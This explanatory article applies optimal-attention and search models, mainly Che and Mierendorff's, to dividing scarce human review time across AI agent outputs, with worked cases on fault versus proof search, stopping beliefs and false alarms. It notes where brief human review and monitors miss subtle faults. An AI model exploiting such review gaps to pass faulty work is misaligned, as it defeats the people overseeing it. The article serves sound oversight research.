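# Dividing limited human review time across AI outputs: what models of optimal attention recommend

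## Why does human review of AI outputs have to be rationed?

AI systems now produce outputs, which can be text, code or actions such as deleting a file, faster than people can check them. Somebody therefore has to decide how to divide reviewers' limited time. Economists, search planners and statisticians built exact models of such decisions long before AI outputs existed.

Suppose a software developer has one hour at the end of the day to review the work of several coding agents, which are AI programs that read files, edit code and run commands on their own. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. Ten such sessions would produce roughly 400 actions, so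 dividing the hour equally would leave about nine seconds to review each one.

The developer has four decisions to make. The first is which of the 400 actions to check. The second is whether to look for a fault, meaning any property that would make the reviewer reject the output, or for proof that the output is right. The third is when to stop checking an output that has shown no fault so far. The fourth is when to do the checks, since a check at the end of the day comes too late for a file that an agent deleted at noon. These decisions affect one another. For example, a developer who decides to check every action has to stop after nine seconds on each.

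### More output than reviewers

Software development has the best figures, because programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which leave a record. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub, the largest host of such code, reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company where management had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though He and colleagues caution that this coarse measure misses many defects.

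A company could try alternatives to rationing. It could insist that a person read every line, but as *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out, the agents could then go no faster than their human readers, which gives up much of the reason for using them. It could hire more reviewers, at a cost that grows with the output. Or it could let software do the first round of checking, as many companies now do, but it would still have to decide which outputs the software should escalate to a person. Ian Foster, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, argues more generally in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) that one person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds, so the problem becomes deciding which agents and behaviors deserve scrutiny.

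The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that human review of AI will be limited more often by time than by the difficulty of understanding the outputs. People could understand almost any single action if they spent long enough on it, but there are too many actions to do this for all of them, so each gets a limited amount of time. The less time reviewers have, the more obvious a fault must be for them to notice it. For example, nine seconds may be enough to notice a command that wipes a disk, but not a security hole that depends on three files at once.

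### What a clean check tells the reviewer

Before looking at an output, the reviewer has some estimate of the probability that it contains a fault, based on experience with the agent and the kind of task. Suppose the estimate is 10%, and the reviewer checks the output for ten minutes and finds nothing. How much should the estimate fall?

If the reviewer knows how often a check catches faults, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the probability that an output is faulty even though the check found nothing. Suppose that ten minutes of checking uncover an existing fault 63% of the time and never flag an acceptable output. A faulty output then passes with probability 0.37. The odds of a fault before the check were 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A clean check changes the odds to 0.37 to 9, which lowers the probability to 3.9%.

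Search planners know the danger of forgetting the areas they have set aside. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and two years of searching failed to find the wreck. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how planners then mapped the wreck's probable location, taking the failed searches into account. After that, one week of undersea search was enough to find it. An earlier acoustic search had apparently passed over the crash site without detecting anything (*Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, 2014). If the planners had treated that area as cleared, they would not have found the wreck.

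The figure of 63% comes from a simple assumption about how discoveries happen. Poisson news is evidence that arrives suddenly, at a random moment, with a constant chance per unit of time spent looking. The detection rate, written λ, is that chance per minute, given that there is something to find. With λ = 0.1, a fault that exists escapes *t* minutes of search with probability e^(−λt), which for ten minutes is 0.37. If *p* is the prior probability of a fault, the belief after *t* clean minutes is

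p(t) = p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p).

Another ten minutes of review without finding a problem would lower the belief from 3.9% to 1.5%, a smaller drop than in the first ten minutes. If the developer's hour were split equally among the actions, each would get nine seconds, which would lower the belief only from 10% to 9.9%.

In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, Che and Mierendorff (2018) model the choice between looking for evidence for and against a hypothesis. They think Poisson news, which arrives as sudden discoveries, fits cases where a single discovery is very informative, such as a criminal investigation. They consider a model with gradual news more suitable for learning from a series of samples, as in a clinical trial. Code review involves both, since a reviewer may suddenly find a password left in the code but gradually form the impression that the code is badly organized.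 Assuming that discoveries arrive at a constant rate is also a simplification, because it ignores reviewers getting tired.

### Misses, false alarms and what a check is worth

However long a reviewer spends checking an output, they must eventually accept it or stop it, and either decision can be wrong. Accepting a faulty output is a miss, and stopping or flagging an acceptable one is a false alarm.

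*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task. The theory behind that term separates a reviewer's ability to tell faulty from acceptable outputs, the sensitivity, from the reviewer's readiness to raise an alarm. If H is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags and F the share of acceptable ones, then sensitivity is

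d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who flags 80% of faulty outputs and 20% of acceptable ones has a d′ of about 1.7. So does a reviewer who flags 95% of the faulty ones and 48% of the acceptable ones. The second person catches more only by being more suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people work with AI, therefore recommends counting false alarms as well as hits, and placing true but surprising statements beside the errors.

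How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on how bad it is to accept a faulty output compared with escalating a sound one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a study of approval gates for coding agents, assigns a penalty of 50 to letting through an action that should have been blocked and 1 to escalating a safe one. Turan chose this ratio, and other ratios would give different results. If correct decisions carry no penalty, accepting an output has the lower expected penalty only when the probability of a fault is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. The output that was reviewed for ten minutes without a fault being found is still above that threshold, at 3.9%. With a detection rate of 0.1, it would need about 17 such minutes to reach the threshold.

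The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with the information rather than without it. Without any check, the developer in the example should stop the output, because the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from stopping it and 0.1 × 50 = 5 from accepting it. A ten-minute check is worth nothing here because it cannot change that decision. Even if it finds no fault, the probability of one is still 3.9%, which is too high to accept the output. A twenty-minute check can change the decision, because a clean result lowers the probability to 1.5%, which is low enough to accept. The expected loss falls from 0.9 to 0.68, a gain of 0.22.

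If missing a fault meant a loss of 5 instead of 50, the developer would accept the output unchecked. Even a short search would then have some value, because finding a fault would reverse that decision. Ten minutes of searching would be worth 0.1 × 0.63 × 5, or about 0.32. Whether to spend those minutes depends on the value of their best other use, which may be high for someone with 399 other actions waiting.

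False alarms use up review time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an automatic monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, producing 10,000 false alarms per million such actions. If a person needs one minute to dismiss each, dismissing them all takes 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

### Too little review and late review

A reviewer may have too little time, or may have enough time but not when it is needed. Shlegeris calls the first problem low throughput and the second high latency. Late review leaves agents idle while they wait for approval, or lets harm happen before anyone checks the output.

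A long wait for review does not by itself show that reviewers are overworked. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, found that pull requests by Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review. A change that an agent submits in the evening waits about as long for a colleague who arrives the next morning with nothing else to do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, limited reviewer capacity does seem to have caused delays. While the load on reviewers doubled, pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable ones, without going through more rounds of revision.

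Different shortages of review time need different remedies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. Delay alone helps only with a temporary rush. If 25 outputs arrive each day and the reviewers can handle 20, after twenty working days there are 100 in the queue and a new arrival waits a week. Adding reviewers does little for an agent that needs an answer at three in the morning if all the reviewers work in the same time zone.

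### What the review is for

How to divide the hour also depends on what the developer wants from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a "human in the loop" to several traditions. In aviation the person is there to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons to authorize grave actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. The aims that matter for dividing review time are stopping harm now, learning how reliable the system is, and influencing how it behaves.

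An invented example shows how far the first two can diverge. Suppose 380 of the 400 actions are routine, each with a 1% chance of a fault, and 20 are risky, each with a 20% chance. About eight faults are then expected, four of them among the risky actions. Suppose also that three minutes are enough to find any fault, so the developer can check twenty actions in the hour. If all faults are equally serious, the developer should check the twenty risky actions to prevent the most harm, and can expect to catch four faults. But anyone who estimated the agents' fault rate from those results alone would put it at 20%, when the true figure is about 2%. Checking twenty actions drawn at random would give an unbiased estimate, but about two times in three the sample would contain no faults. The developer would therefore prevent very little harm and would need many such hours to estimate the rate well.

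Review can also influence what the system does later. If the reviewer's verdicts go into training, a check can be useful even when the action is long past and did no damage, and its value depends on how much the system learns from the verdict. Shlegeris raises the possibility that large models will learn so efficiently from feedback that it is better to collect far fewer verdicts and spend much more on each than to look quickly at everything. Expecting a check can also influence behavior, as it does with taxpayers who know they may be audited, so the chance of a check matters as well as its result.

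### Where the models come from

Che and Mierendorff build on early work about when to stop gathering evidence, by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1947 and by Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick in 1949. Che and Mierendorff's examples are voters, jurors and scientists, while search theory developed from the search for lost ships and aircraft. Some researchers have applied parts of this work to AI, as Turan does with unequal costs. However, no published work appears to apply Che and Mierendorff's model to the review of AI outputs, and He and colleagues call the allocation of scarce human attention across AI output an open question. Much of the application of these models to AI review is therefore reasoning by analogy.

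The analogy with searching for a wreck is weaker in two respects. A wreck lies in one spot, but a model may repeat the same mistake across dozens of outputs. Finding it once should therefore make the reviewer more suspicious of the others. What counts as a fault also depends partly on the reviewer, whereas everyone agrees on what a wreck is. When Turan had a language model judge 125 agent actions in the role of three different reviewers, the cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87.

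An organization can at least measure the detection rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known bad outputs to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each output and find 12 of 20 planted faults, the formula for Poisson news gives a λ of about 0.09 per minute, provided that the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones.

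## When checking one output, should a reviewer look for faults or for proof that it is right?

Suppose a coding agent has deleted 300 files that looked unused. The developer has limited time to check the deletion and must decide how to divide it between two searches. One is for a file that the project still needs, which would show that the deletion was a mistake. The other is for proof that the deletion was right, such as a list from the project's owner naming exactly those files.

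Che and Mierendorff model this kind of choice, and their mathematics applies to any decision-maker, including a reviewer. Their results favor looking for proof when the reviewer is unsure about the output and has time to spare, and looking for faults when the reviewer is already fairly confident or is short of time. If proof is much harder to find than faults, as it is for most text and code, looking for faults is better in almost every case.

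### How the model works

An output is either acceptable or faulty, and the reviewer must eventually accept or reject it. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the output is acceptable, so the probability of a fault is 1 − *p*. At any moment the reviewer can decide or keep searching. Each minute of searching uses review time worth *c*, which rises when many outputs are waiting for the same reviewer.

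The reviewer divides one unit of attention between two searches. A share α goes to proof search, which looks for conclusive evidence that the output is acceptable, and the remaining 1 − α goes to fault search, which looks for conclusive evidence that it is faulty. If the output is acceptable, the reviewer finds proof with a chance of αλ per minute. If it is faulty, the reviewer finds the fault with a chance of (1 − α)λ per minute. Either discovery ends the review, because neither search ever produces false evidence.

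Until something turns up, the reviewer's belief changes according to Bayes' rule:

dp/dt = −λ(2α − 1)p(1 − p).

If a reviewer looks only for faults (α = 0) and has found nothing so far, the belief that the output is acceptable rises, because the reviewer would probably have found a fault by now if there were one. The belief falls if the reviewer looks only for proof (α = 1), since an acceptable output would probably have been proved right by now. If the reviewer divides attention equally, the belief stays the same, because finding nothing is equally likely whether the output is faulty or acceptable.

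Finding nothing can raise or lower a reviewer's confidence, depending on what the reviewer was looking for. In the earlier example, ten minutes of looking for faults without finding any raised the probability that the output was acceptable from 90% to 96%. Ten minutes of looking for proof without finding it, at the same detection rate, would have lowered that probability to 77%. A reviewer who reports only "I spent ten minutes and found nothing" therefore omits what a colleague most needs to know, which is whether the search was for faults or for proof.

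Che and Mierendorff's terms are easy to misread. They describe each search as consulting a biased news source. A source biased toward acceptance reports that the output is fine unless it has conclusive evidence of a fault. When a reviewer who already thinks the output is fine consults this source, Che and Mierendorff call it "own-biased" learning, because the source leans the same way as the reviewer. But the only thing the reviewer can learn for certain from it is that they were wrong. Own-biased learning is therefore a search for disconfirming evidence, and "opposite-biased" learning is a search for confirming evidence. Che and Mierendorff used the plainer names "contradictory" and "confirmatory" in slides for an earlier talk, *Optimal Sequential Decision with Limited Attention* (2017).

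A reviewer who looks for faults is seeking disconfirming evidence if they think the output is probably good, and confirming evidence if they think it is probably bad.

### With time for one look, and with time for two

Che and Mierendorff introduce their results with a small example in which time is divided into separate periods. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. Each period of searching subtracts 0.125 from that value and has a 0.85 probability of finding the evidence if it exists.

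Suppose a reviewer thinks an output is 70% likely to be acceptable and has time for only one period of search. Under fault search, they accept the output unless they find a fault. The probability that the output is faulty and the search misses the fault is 0.3 × 0.15, or 4.5%. Under proof search, they reject the output unless they find proof that it is acceptable. The probability that it is acceptable and the search misses the proof is 0.7 × 0.15, or 10.5%. After a deduction for searching, fault search is worth 0.785 and proof search 0.665, compared with 0.4 for deciding at once.

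Searching for faults does better because a reviewer who finds none accepts an output that was probably acceptable to begin with. If the reviewer starts out 90% confident in the output, searching for proof has no value, because failing to find it would lower that belief to 57% and they would still accept the output. In a single period, then, it is always best to search for disconfirming evidence, provided that searching is worthwhile.

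A second period changes the answer for moderate beliefs. Che and Mierendorff find that the decision maker should act at once if *p* is below 0.07 or above 0.93. Between 0.07 and 0.27, and between 0.73 and 0.93, they should look for disconfirming evidence once and then decide. Between 0.27 and 0.73 they should start by looking for confirming evidence.

If the reviewer initially puts the chance that the output is acceptable at 70%, for instance, they should now start with proof search. If they find proof, they accept the output and skip the second period. If they find none, their belief falls to 26%, and they look for proof again. The output is then probably faulty, so proof would be disconfirming evidence. The reviewer wrongly rejects an acceptable output only if both searches miss the proof, and the probability of this is 0.7 × 0.15², or 1.6%. This plan is worth 0.793, slightly more than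 the 0.785 from one period of fault search. A second period of fault search would not help, because finding no fault in the first raises the belief to 94%, and further checking is then not worth the time.

### How the price of time changes the search

In the full model, time is continuous and the reviewer can search for as long as they like. In the main theorem, the best strategy depends on the cost of searching, *c*. If *c* is high, the reviewer should always decide at once. If it is moderate, they should decide at once when nearly certain and otherwise look for disconfirming evidence. If it is low, they should still decide at once when nearly certain and look for disconfirming evidence when somewhat less certain, but they should look for confirming evidence when their belief is in the middle of the range.

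The boundaries between these cases are simple when a delay costs the same amount for every minute and later payoffs count as much as earlier ones, a reasonable assumption for checks that last minutes. Let *M* be the loss from a miss, compared with rejecting the faulty output, and *A* the loss from a false alarm, compared with accepting the acceptable one. Searching is worthwhile at some beliefs only if

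c < λMA / (M + A),

and looking for confirming evidence is worthwhile at some beliefs only if

c < λ·min(M, A) / (1 + e²),

where 1 + e² is about 8.4.

Che and Mierendorff explain the pattern as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A reviewer who looks for disconfirming evidence will finish soon, because they either find it or grow more confident without it until they are sure enough to decide. However, they sometimes decide wrongly. A reviewer who looks for confirming evidence never errs in this model, because they decide only when they have conclusive evidence, but the search can take a long time. They become less sure as it goes on without success, and eventually they divide their attention equally between the two searches until one succeeds.

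When the reviewer is nearly certain, the fast method takes little time and the remaining risk is small, so speed matters more. In the middle of the range, the fast method loses much of its advantage because the reviewer has to search longer before they are confident enough to stop.

Che and Mierendorff describe mathematicians working in both ways. A mathematician who is nearly convinced that a proof is right looks for a mistake in it and, on finding none, declares it correct. One who accepts only conclusive evidence would first try to prove a promising conjecture, and try to disprove it only after many failures had raised doubts.

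### When to stop looking for a fault

Suppose the reviewer intends to accept the output unless a fault turns up, and considers searching for a little longer. The chance of finding a fault is λ(1 − *p*) per minute, and finding one avoids a loss of *M*. Searching is therefore worth λ(1 − *p*)*M* per minute, and it costs *c*. The reviewer should stop and accept the output once the probability of a fault has fallen to

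1 − p = c / (λM).

This is the stopping belief, and the paper's general formula reduces to it when there is no discounting. At the other end of the range, the reviewer should reject an output without further search once the probability that it is acceptable falls to c/(λA).

The 2% threshold that followed from Turan's penalties depends only on the two kinds of loss, but the stopping belief also depends on the value of a minute of the reviewer's time and how much a minute of searching is likely to find. A reviewer with a better search tool (a higher λ) should demand more certainty before accepting, because each further minute achieves more.

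### A worked case

Suppose λ is 0.2 per minute for both searches, so evidence that exists takes five minutes to find on average. Either mistake costs 100, and a minute of review costs 1. For some beliefs about whether the output is right, searching is worthwhile if a minute costs less than 10, but looking for confirming evidence is worthwhile only if a minute costs less than about 2.4. Since a minute costs 1 here, each kind of search is worthwhile for some beliefs. The reviewer should accept an output without further search once the probability of a fault falls to 1/(0.2 × 100), or 5%.

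Accepting an output unchecked when it is 80% likely to be acceptable has an expected loss of 20. Each minute of fault search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the output is acceptable by e^0.2, or about 1.22. The odds have to rise from 4 to 1 (80%) to 19 to 1 (95%), which takes 7.8 minutes if the reviewer finds no fault.

Che and Mierendorff (2019), in *Online Appendix for "Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention"*, derive formulas for the expected time and value of each strategy. When later payoffs are not discounted, the expected cost of fault search, including mistakes, is

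(c/λ)·[1 + p·ln(19(1 − p)/p)],

where 19 is the odds at the stopping belief. For *p* = 0.8 this comes to 11.2. About 7.0 of it is time, and the other 4.2 comes from the 4.2% chance that the output is faulty and the reviewer accepts it.

If the reviewer starts with proof search instead, 6.9 fruitless minutes bring the belief from 80% down to 50%. From then on they divide their attention equally until they find either proof or a fault. For beliefs of 50% or more, the expected cost of this plan is

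(c/λ)·[3 − 2p + (1 − p)·ln(p/(1 − p))],

which is 8.4 for *p* = 0.8. The whole amount is time, since this plan involves no mistakes. Compared with fault search, the reviewer spends 1.4 minutes more on average and avoids an expected loss of 4.2.

For an output that is 94% likely to be acceptable, fault search is instead the better choice. It takes at most one minute to reach 95% and has an expected loss of 5.9, mostly from missed faults, compared with 6.4 for proof search. Accepting the output unchecked has an expected loss of 6.0, so fault search improves on it only slightly.

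The reviewer should switch from one search to the other at the point where the two formulas are equal. The same calculation gives the lower half of the range, because the two mistakes are equally bad here.

| Probability that the output is acceptable | Best course | Evidence sought |
|---|---|---|
| below 5% | reject unchecked | none |
| 5% to 7% | proof search | disconfirming |
| 7% to 50% | fault search | confirming |
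| exactly 50% | half of each | both |
| 50% to 93% | proof search | confirming |
| 93% to 95% | fault search | disconfirming |
| above 95% | accept unchecked | none |

The zones for disconfirming evidence are only two percentage points wide, but they widen quickly as the cost of time rises. If a minute costs 3 instead of 1, confirming evidence is no longer worth looking for at any belief, and the reviewer should accept at a fault probability of 15%. For the output at 80%, looking for faults now costs 19.2 and takes at most 1.7 minutes, while looking for proof costs 25.2. If a minute costs 4 or more, the reviewer should accept this output without looking at it. The right way to treat an output can therefore depend on how busy the reviewer is.

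Costlier mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose a miss costs 1,000, while a minute still costs 1 and nothing else changes. After a clean search for faults, the reviewer should now accept an output only if the probability of a fault has fallen to 0.5%. For the output that is 94% likely to be right, fault search would take up to 12.7 minutes and cost 16.9 in expectation. Proof search still costs 6.4 because it never ends in a mistake. Che and Mierendorff prove more generally that as mistakes become more costly, the decision maker should search over a wider range of beliefs, and confirming evidence becomes the better target over more of that range.

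The choice also depends on which of the two mistakes is worse. In their 2017 talk, Che and Mierendorff compared a trial jury, for which convicting an innocent person is the worse error, with a grand jury, for which failing to indict a guilty one is worse. With the payoffs they chose, searching is too burdensome for confirming evidence to be worth seeking. The trial jury should look for proof of guilt when it puts the chance of guilt between 20% and about 83%, and acquit if it finds none. The grand jury should look for proof of innocence when it puts the chance of guilt between about 17% and 80%, and indict if it finds none. A reviewer who fears misses much more than false alarms resembles the trial jury and, over most of the range, should look for proof that the output is right and reject it if they find none.

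### Outputs that cannot be proved right

For most AI outputs, proof is harder to find than faults, although the discussion so far has treated them as equally easy to find. A single bad part can make an output faulty, so proving it right requires checking every part. Confirming one claim in a report with fifty claims shows little about the other forty-nine, but finding one invented claim may be enough to reject the report. Similarly, one failed test can show that a program is wrong, while a hundred passed tests show only that it works on the inputs tested.

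Where no conclusive proof exists, the reviewer can only search for faults or decide. In the worked case, they should reject an output at once if it is less than about 7% likely to be acceptable, and otherwise search until they find a fault or are 95% sure the output is acceptable. When the starting probability is 80%, the lack of possible proof raises the expected loss by the equivalent of 2.8 minutes of review, from 8.4 to 11.2. When it is 30%, the search could last 19 minutes. In every case, 5% of the outputs accepted after a clean search will be faulty. Searching longer lowers this share but cannot bring it to zero.

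Fault search can be the better choice even when proof is possible to find. In an extension of their model, Che and Mierendorff let the two kinds of evidence arrive at different rates. If the gap is large and the cost of searching is moderate, the decision maker never looks for the evidence that is harder to find. In the worked case, a fairly small gap is enough, such as when proof takes ten minutes to find on average and faults still take five. For the output at 80%, the cost of starting with proof search then rises from 8.4 to 14.4, while fault search still costs 11.2. At every belief, either fault search or deciding at once is now better than proof search.

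The case for looking for proof that an output is right is strongest when the task has been set up so that proof is quick to obtain. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in a formal language, because a computer can check every step. Once the program accepts the proof, the reviewer no longer has to look for errors in the argument, but they still have to read the formal statement to make sure it expresses the theorem they wanted. That usually takes far less time than reading the proof. Some ordinary tasks also allow a complete check. If an agent has moved a million records to a new database, a program can compare the two copies in full. If it has changed a function that takes only a few hundred possible inputs, the developer can test them all.

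Proof is sometimes easier to find than a fault. For example, an AI system may cite a paper that does not exist. Finding the paper in a library catalog proves that it is real, while a failed search only makes the reviewer more suspicious as it goes on, since the paper might be listed somewhere else. It therefore makes sense to look for the paper and reject the citation if it does not turn up within a reasonable time. To check whether the paper supports the claim, the reviewer still has to read it.

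A reviewer can apply this distinction to the parts of a single output. In a report, they could look up each reference and recompute each sum, because proving these right takes little time, and then spend the rest of their time looking for faults in the argument.

### Weak evidence, accidental finds and deadlines

In practice, evidence is often inconclusive. A code scanner's warning may point to a real fault or to harmless code that looks unusual. Che and Mierendorff find that their results still hold if false evidence is rare enough that the decision maker should act on the first discovery. Their 2017 slides give one example that meets this condition, where false evidence arrives at 3% of the rate of true evidence, and one that doesn't, where it arrives at 20%. In the second example, the decision maker should sometimes keep searching after a discovery, and the best plan is much more complicated.

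Bayes' rule shows why the rate of false evidence matters so much. Suppose a warning appears for an output that seemed 80% likely to be acceptable. If acceptable outputs trigger warnings 3% as often as faulty ones, the probability of a fault rises from 20% to 89%, and the reviewer might well reject the output. If they trigger warnings 20% as often, the probability rises only to 56%, and the reviewer should probably examine the warning first.

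A warning is also less likely to be right when the reviewer is already confident that the output is acceptable. With the 3% rate, if an output seemed 94% likely to be acceptable, a warning raises the probability of a fault to 68%, not 89%. Che and Mierendorff note that decisions based on early discoveries are therefore more accurate than those based on late ones, a pattern often seen in psychology experiments.

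A reviewer might also choose weaker evidence because it is quicker to get, such as by skimming an output for signs of carelessness instead of looking for a definite error. Che and Mierendorff allow for this by letting the decision maker choose among many kinds of evidence, where less informative signals arrive more often. They prove that, among these kinds, seeking conclusive evidence is always at least as good as seeking weaker evidence. The result depends on how much faster weaker evidence arrives in their model, and nobody appears to have measured this for the review of AI outputs.

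Reviewers often find things they were not looking for. A developer searching a file for security holes may come across a comment that explains why the suspicious code is safe. Che and Mierendorff model this by assuming that some attention always goes to the other kind of evidence. Searching is then a little less valuable, because the reviewer cannot concentrate fully on what they most want to find. In the worked case, if a tenth of the reviewer's attention always strays, they should accept the output once the probability of a fault falls to 5.6%, instead of 5%. Looking for confirming evidence stays worthwhile up to a somewhat higher value of reviewer time, because a reviewer who follows that strategy ends up dividing their attention anyway.

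Accidental finds could also come without slowing the main search. If a single careful reading revealed faults and proof equally well, each at the full rate of 0.2, the reviewer would not have to choose between them. The search would take five minutes on average whatever the initial belief, down from 8.4 for the output at 80%. Che and Mierendorff use this case only as a theoretical upper limit, but it suggests that reviewers would save time if an output were arranged so that the same reading could both expose its faults and establish that it is right.

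Deadlines favor fault search when the reviewer starts out fairly confident. Suppose the developer has only three minutes to check the output that is 80% likely to be acceptable. If they search for proof and find none, their belief that it is acceptable falls to 69%, which is still high enough to accept it. They would accept the output either way, so the search would be wasted. Three minutes of fault search would reduce the expected cost from 20 to 13.8. Proof search on its own can change the decision only if it lasts longer than 6.9 minutes, when the belief falls below 50% if no proof has been found.

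Che and Mierendorff conjecture that people facing a firm deadline should increasingly seek disconfirming evidence as it approaches, as in the single-period example. They mention a study of the 2004 US election by the communication researcher Natalie Stroud, who found that voters turned more to like-minded media as election day approached. This fits the conjecture because, in the model, like-minded media are where voters would find conclusive evidence against their own view. Voters may have had other reasons, though.

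The basic model also assumes that the reviewer has only two options and that the output can be in only two states. In practice, a reviewer often has a third option, such as sending the output to a specialist. Che and Mierendorff show how to add such options, and a good enough one can replace searching when the reviewer's belief is middling. If a specialist's opinion settled the matter at a total cost of 7, the reviewer in the worked case should send the output at 80% to the specialist rather than start a search that costs 8.4. Extending the model to more than two states is harder. An output may have several independent faults, some trivial and some serious, and a reviewer who finds one still does not know about the others. Che and Mierendorff expect a general solution for many states to be intractable.

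### If the reviewer could choose any kind of evidence

Che and Mierendorff fix in advance what each search can find and how fast. Zhong (2019), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition*, lets the decision maker freely choose what evidence to look for, whether small clues or decisive ones, for or against their current belief. The effort required depends on how fast the search reduces their uncertainty. Doubling that speed more than doubles the effort per minute, which gives them a reason to spread the work over time.

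Zhong also assumes that the decision maker discounts later payoffs. Under these conditions, they should look for evidence that arrives suddenly and confirms what they already think more likely, and should act as soon as it arrives. Until then, they become less certain and should look for rarer but more precise evidence. In Zhong's example, a firm tests its most promising technology first, using a test that is hard to pass, and makes later tests even harder.

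This agrees with Che and Mierendorff's advice to look for proof when checking the output at 80%, but not with their advice for the output at 94%, where they recommend looking for faults because the belief is close to the stopping belief. Zhong attributes the disagreement to the kinds of evidence available. A reviewer who is nearly certain would ideally look for quick, weak confirmation that is just enough to reach the stopping belief. Che and Mierendorff's model has no such evidence, but searching for faults and finding none is a good substitute, because each minute without a fault confirms the belief a little.

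The advice to seek confirmation also depends on discounting. Someone who discounts the future gains more from finishing early than they lose from finishing late by the same amount, so they prefer a search that may end very soon even if it may also drag on, as a search for confirmation may. Zhong shows that this preference disappears if every minute of delay is equally bad. All strategies that lead to the same final beliefs and reduce uncertainty at the same rate then take equally long on average and are equally good. That assumption is more natural for a reviewer working through a queue, so Zhong's theorem gives such a reviewer little reason to look for confirmation. The advantage of searching for confirmation in the worked case comes from Che and Mierendorff's assumption about how fast each search works.

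An earlier version of the model shows how sensitive the answer is to the model's assumptions. Che and Mierendorff's 2016 talk slides, *Optimal Sequential Decision with Limited Attention*, consider evidence that always arrives at the same rate but carries a larger penalty the further it moves the belief. When they measured that penalty by entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and included discounting, seeking confirming evidence was never the best strategy in their numerical examples. To know which search suits its reviewers, an organization would therefore have to measure how long each search takes to succeed on its own outputs.

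### Do doubtful outputs end up safer?

Two other families of models describe how people gather evidence before a decision. In rational inattention models, a person chooses what to learn, and more informative evidence requires more attention. In drift-diffusion models, noisy evidence arrives continuously, and the person decides when the balance of evidence reaches a boundary. The two are closely related. *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling* (Hébert and Woodford, 2017) derives the attention requirement in rational inattention models from a process in which evidence accumulates gradually.

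Che and Mierendorff point out that in the usual versions of both models, the accuracy of a decision does not depend on the initial belief, as long as the person gathers some evidence. If a reviewer accepts outputs at 95% confidence, 5% of the accepted outputs are faulty, whether they looked doubtful or promising at the start. The initial belief affects how long the reviewer takes to reach that confidence.

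In Che and Mierendorff's model, accuracy does depend on the initial belief. In the worked case, if the reviewer initially thinks an output is 80% likely to be right, they accept it only after finding proof, so none of these accepted outputs are faulty. If they start at 94%, they search for faults for at most a minute, and 5% of the outputs they accept are faulty. Accepted outputs are therefore more often faulty if they looked better at first. The reviewer is still right to stop searching, because catching the remaining faults would take more time than it is worth.

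The difference disappears when reviewers can only search for faults, because every output they accept then carries the same 5% risk, as in the other two models. An organization could test which model fits its reviewers by recording how suspicious they are of each output before checking it, then comparing how many faults are later found in accepted outputs at each level of suspicion. Laboratory experiments offer a more direct test because researchers can observe which evidence people choose to look for.

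## How should review time be divided among many outputs?

A reviewer with several outputs waiting should spend the next minute wherever it is likely to prevent the most harm. That depends on how likely an output is to be faulty, how much damage the fault would do, and how quickly a search would find it. The longer the reviewer searches an output without finding a fault, the less valuable another minute on it becomes, so at some point the reviewer should move on. Search planners worked out this rule for finding submarines, and it applies to AI outputs with a few changes. However, the rule depends on estimates of risk, and bad estimates can make it worse than dividing the time equally.

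### The search rule

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces the theory to a US Navy group that looked for efficient ways to detect enemy submarines during the Second World War. Bernard Koopman wrote up the early results, and his paper *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953) gave a simple mathematical solution for dividing limited effort between two related tasks. The US Coast Guard's rescue-planning software is still based on this theory.

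The early work assumed that the chance of finding a target rises with effort as it does with Poisson news. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (De Guenin, 1961) extended the solution to any relationship between effort and the chance of detection.

For an AI output, let *q* be the probability that it is faulty, *h* the harm if the reviewer accepts it with the fault, and *t* the minutes they spend searching it. If they accept every output in which they find no fault, the search prevents an expected harm of

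q·h·(1 − e^(−λt)),

and one more minute prevents about

λ·q·h·e^(−λt).

*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes this last quantity as a rate of return on effort. The reviewer should work on the output with the highest rate until its rate falls to that of the next-best output, then divide their time between the two so that the rates stay equal. They should add each further output when the shared rate falls to that output's rate.

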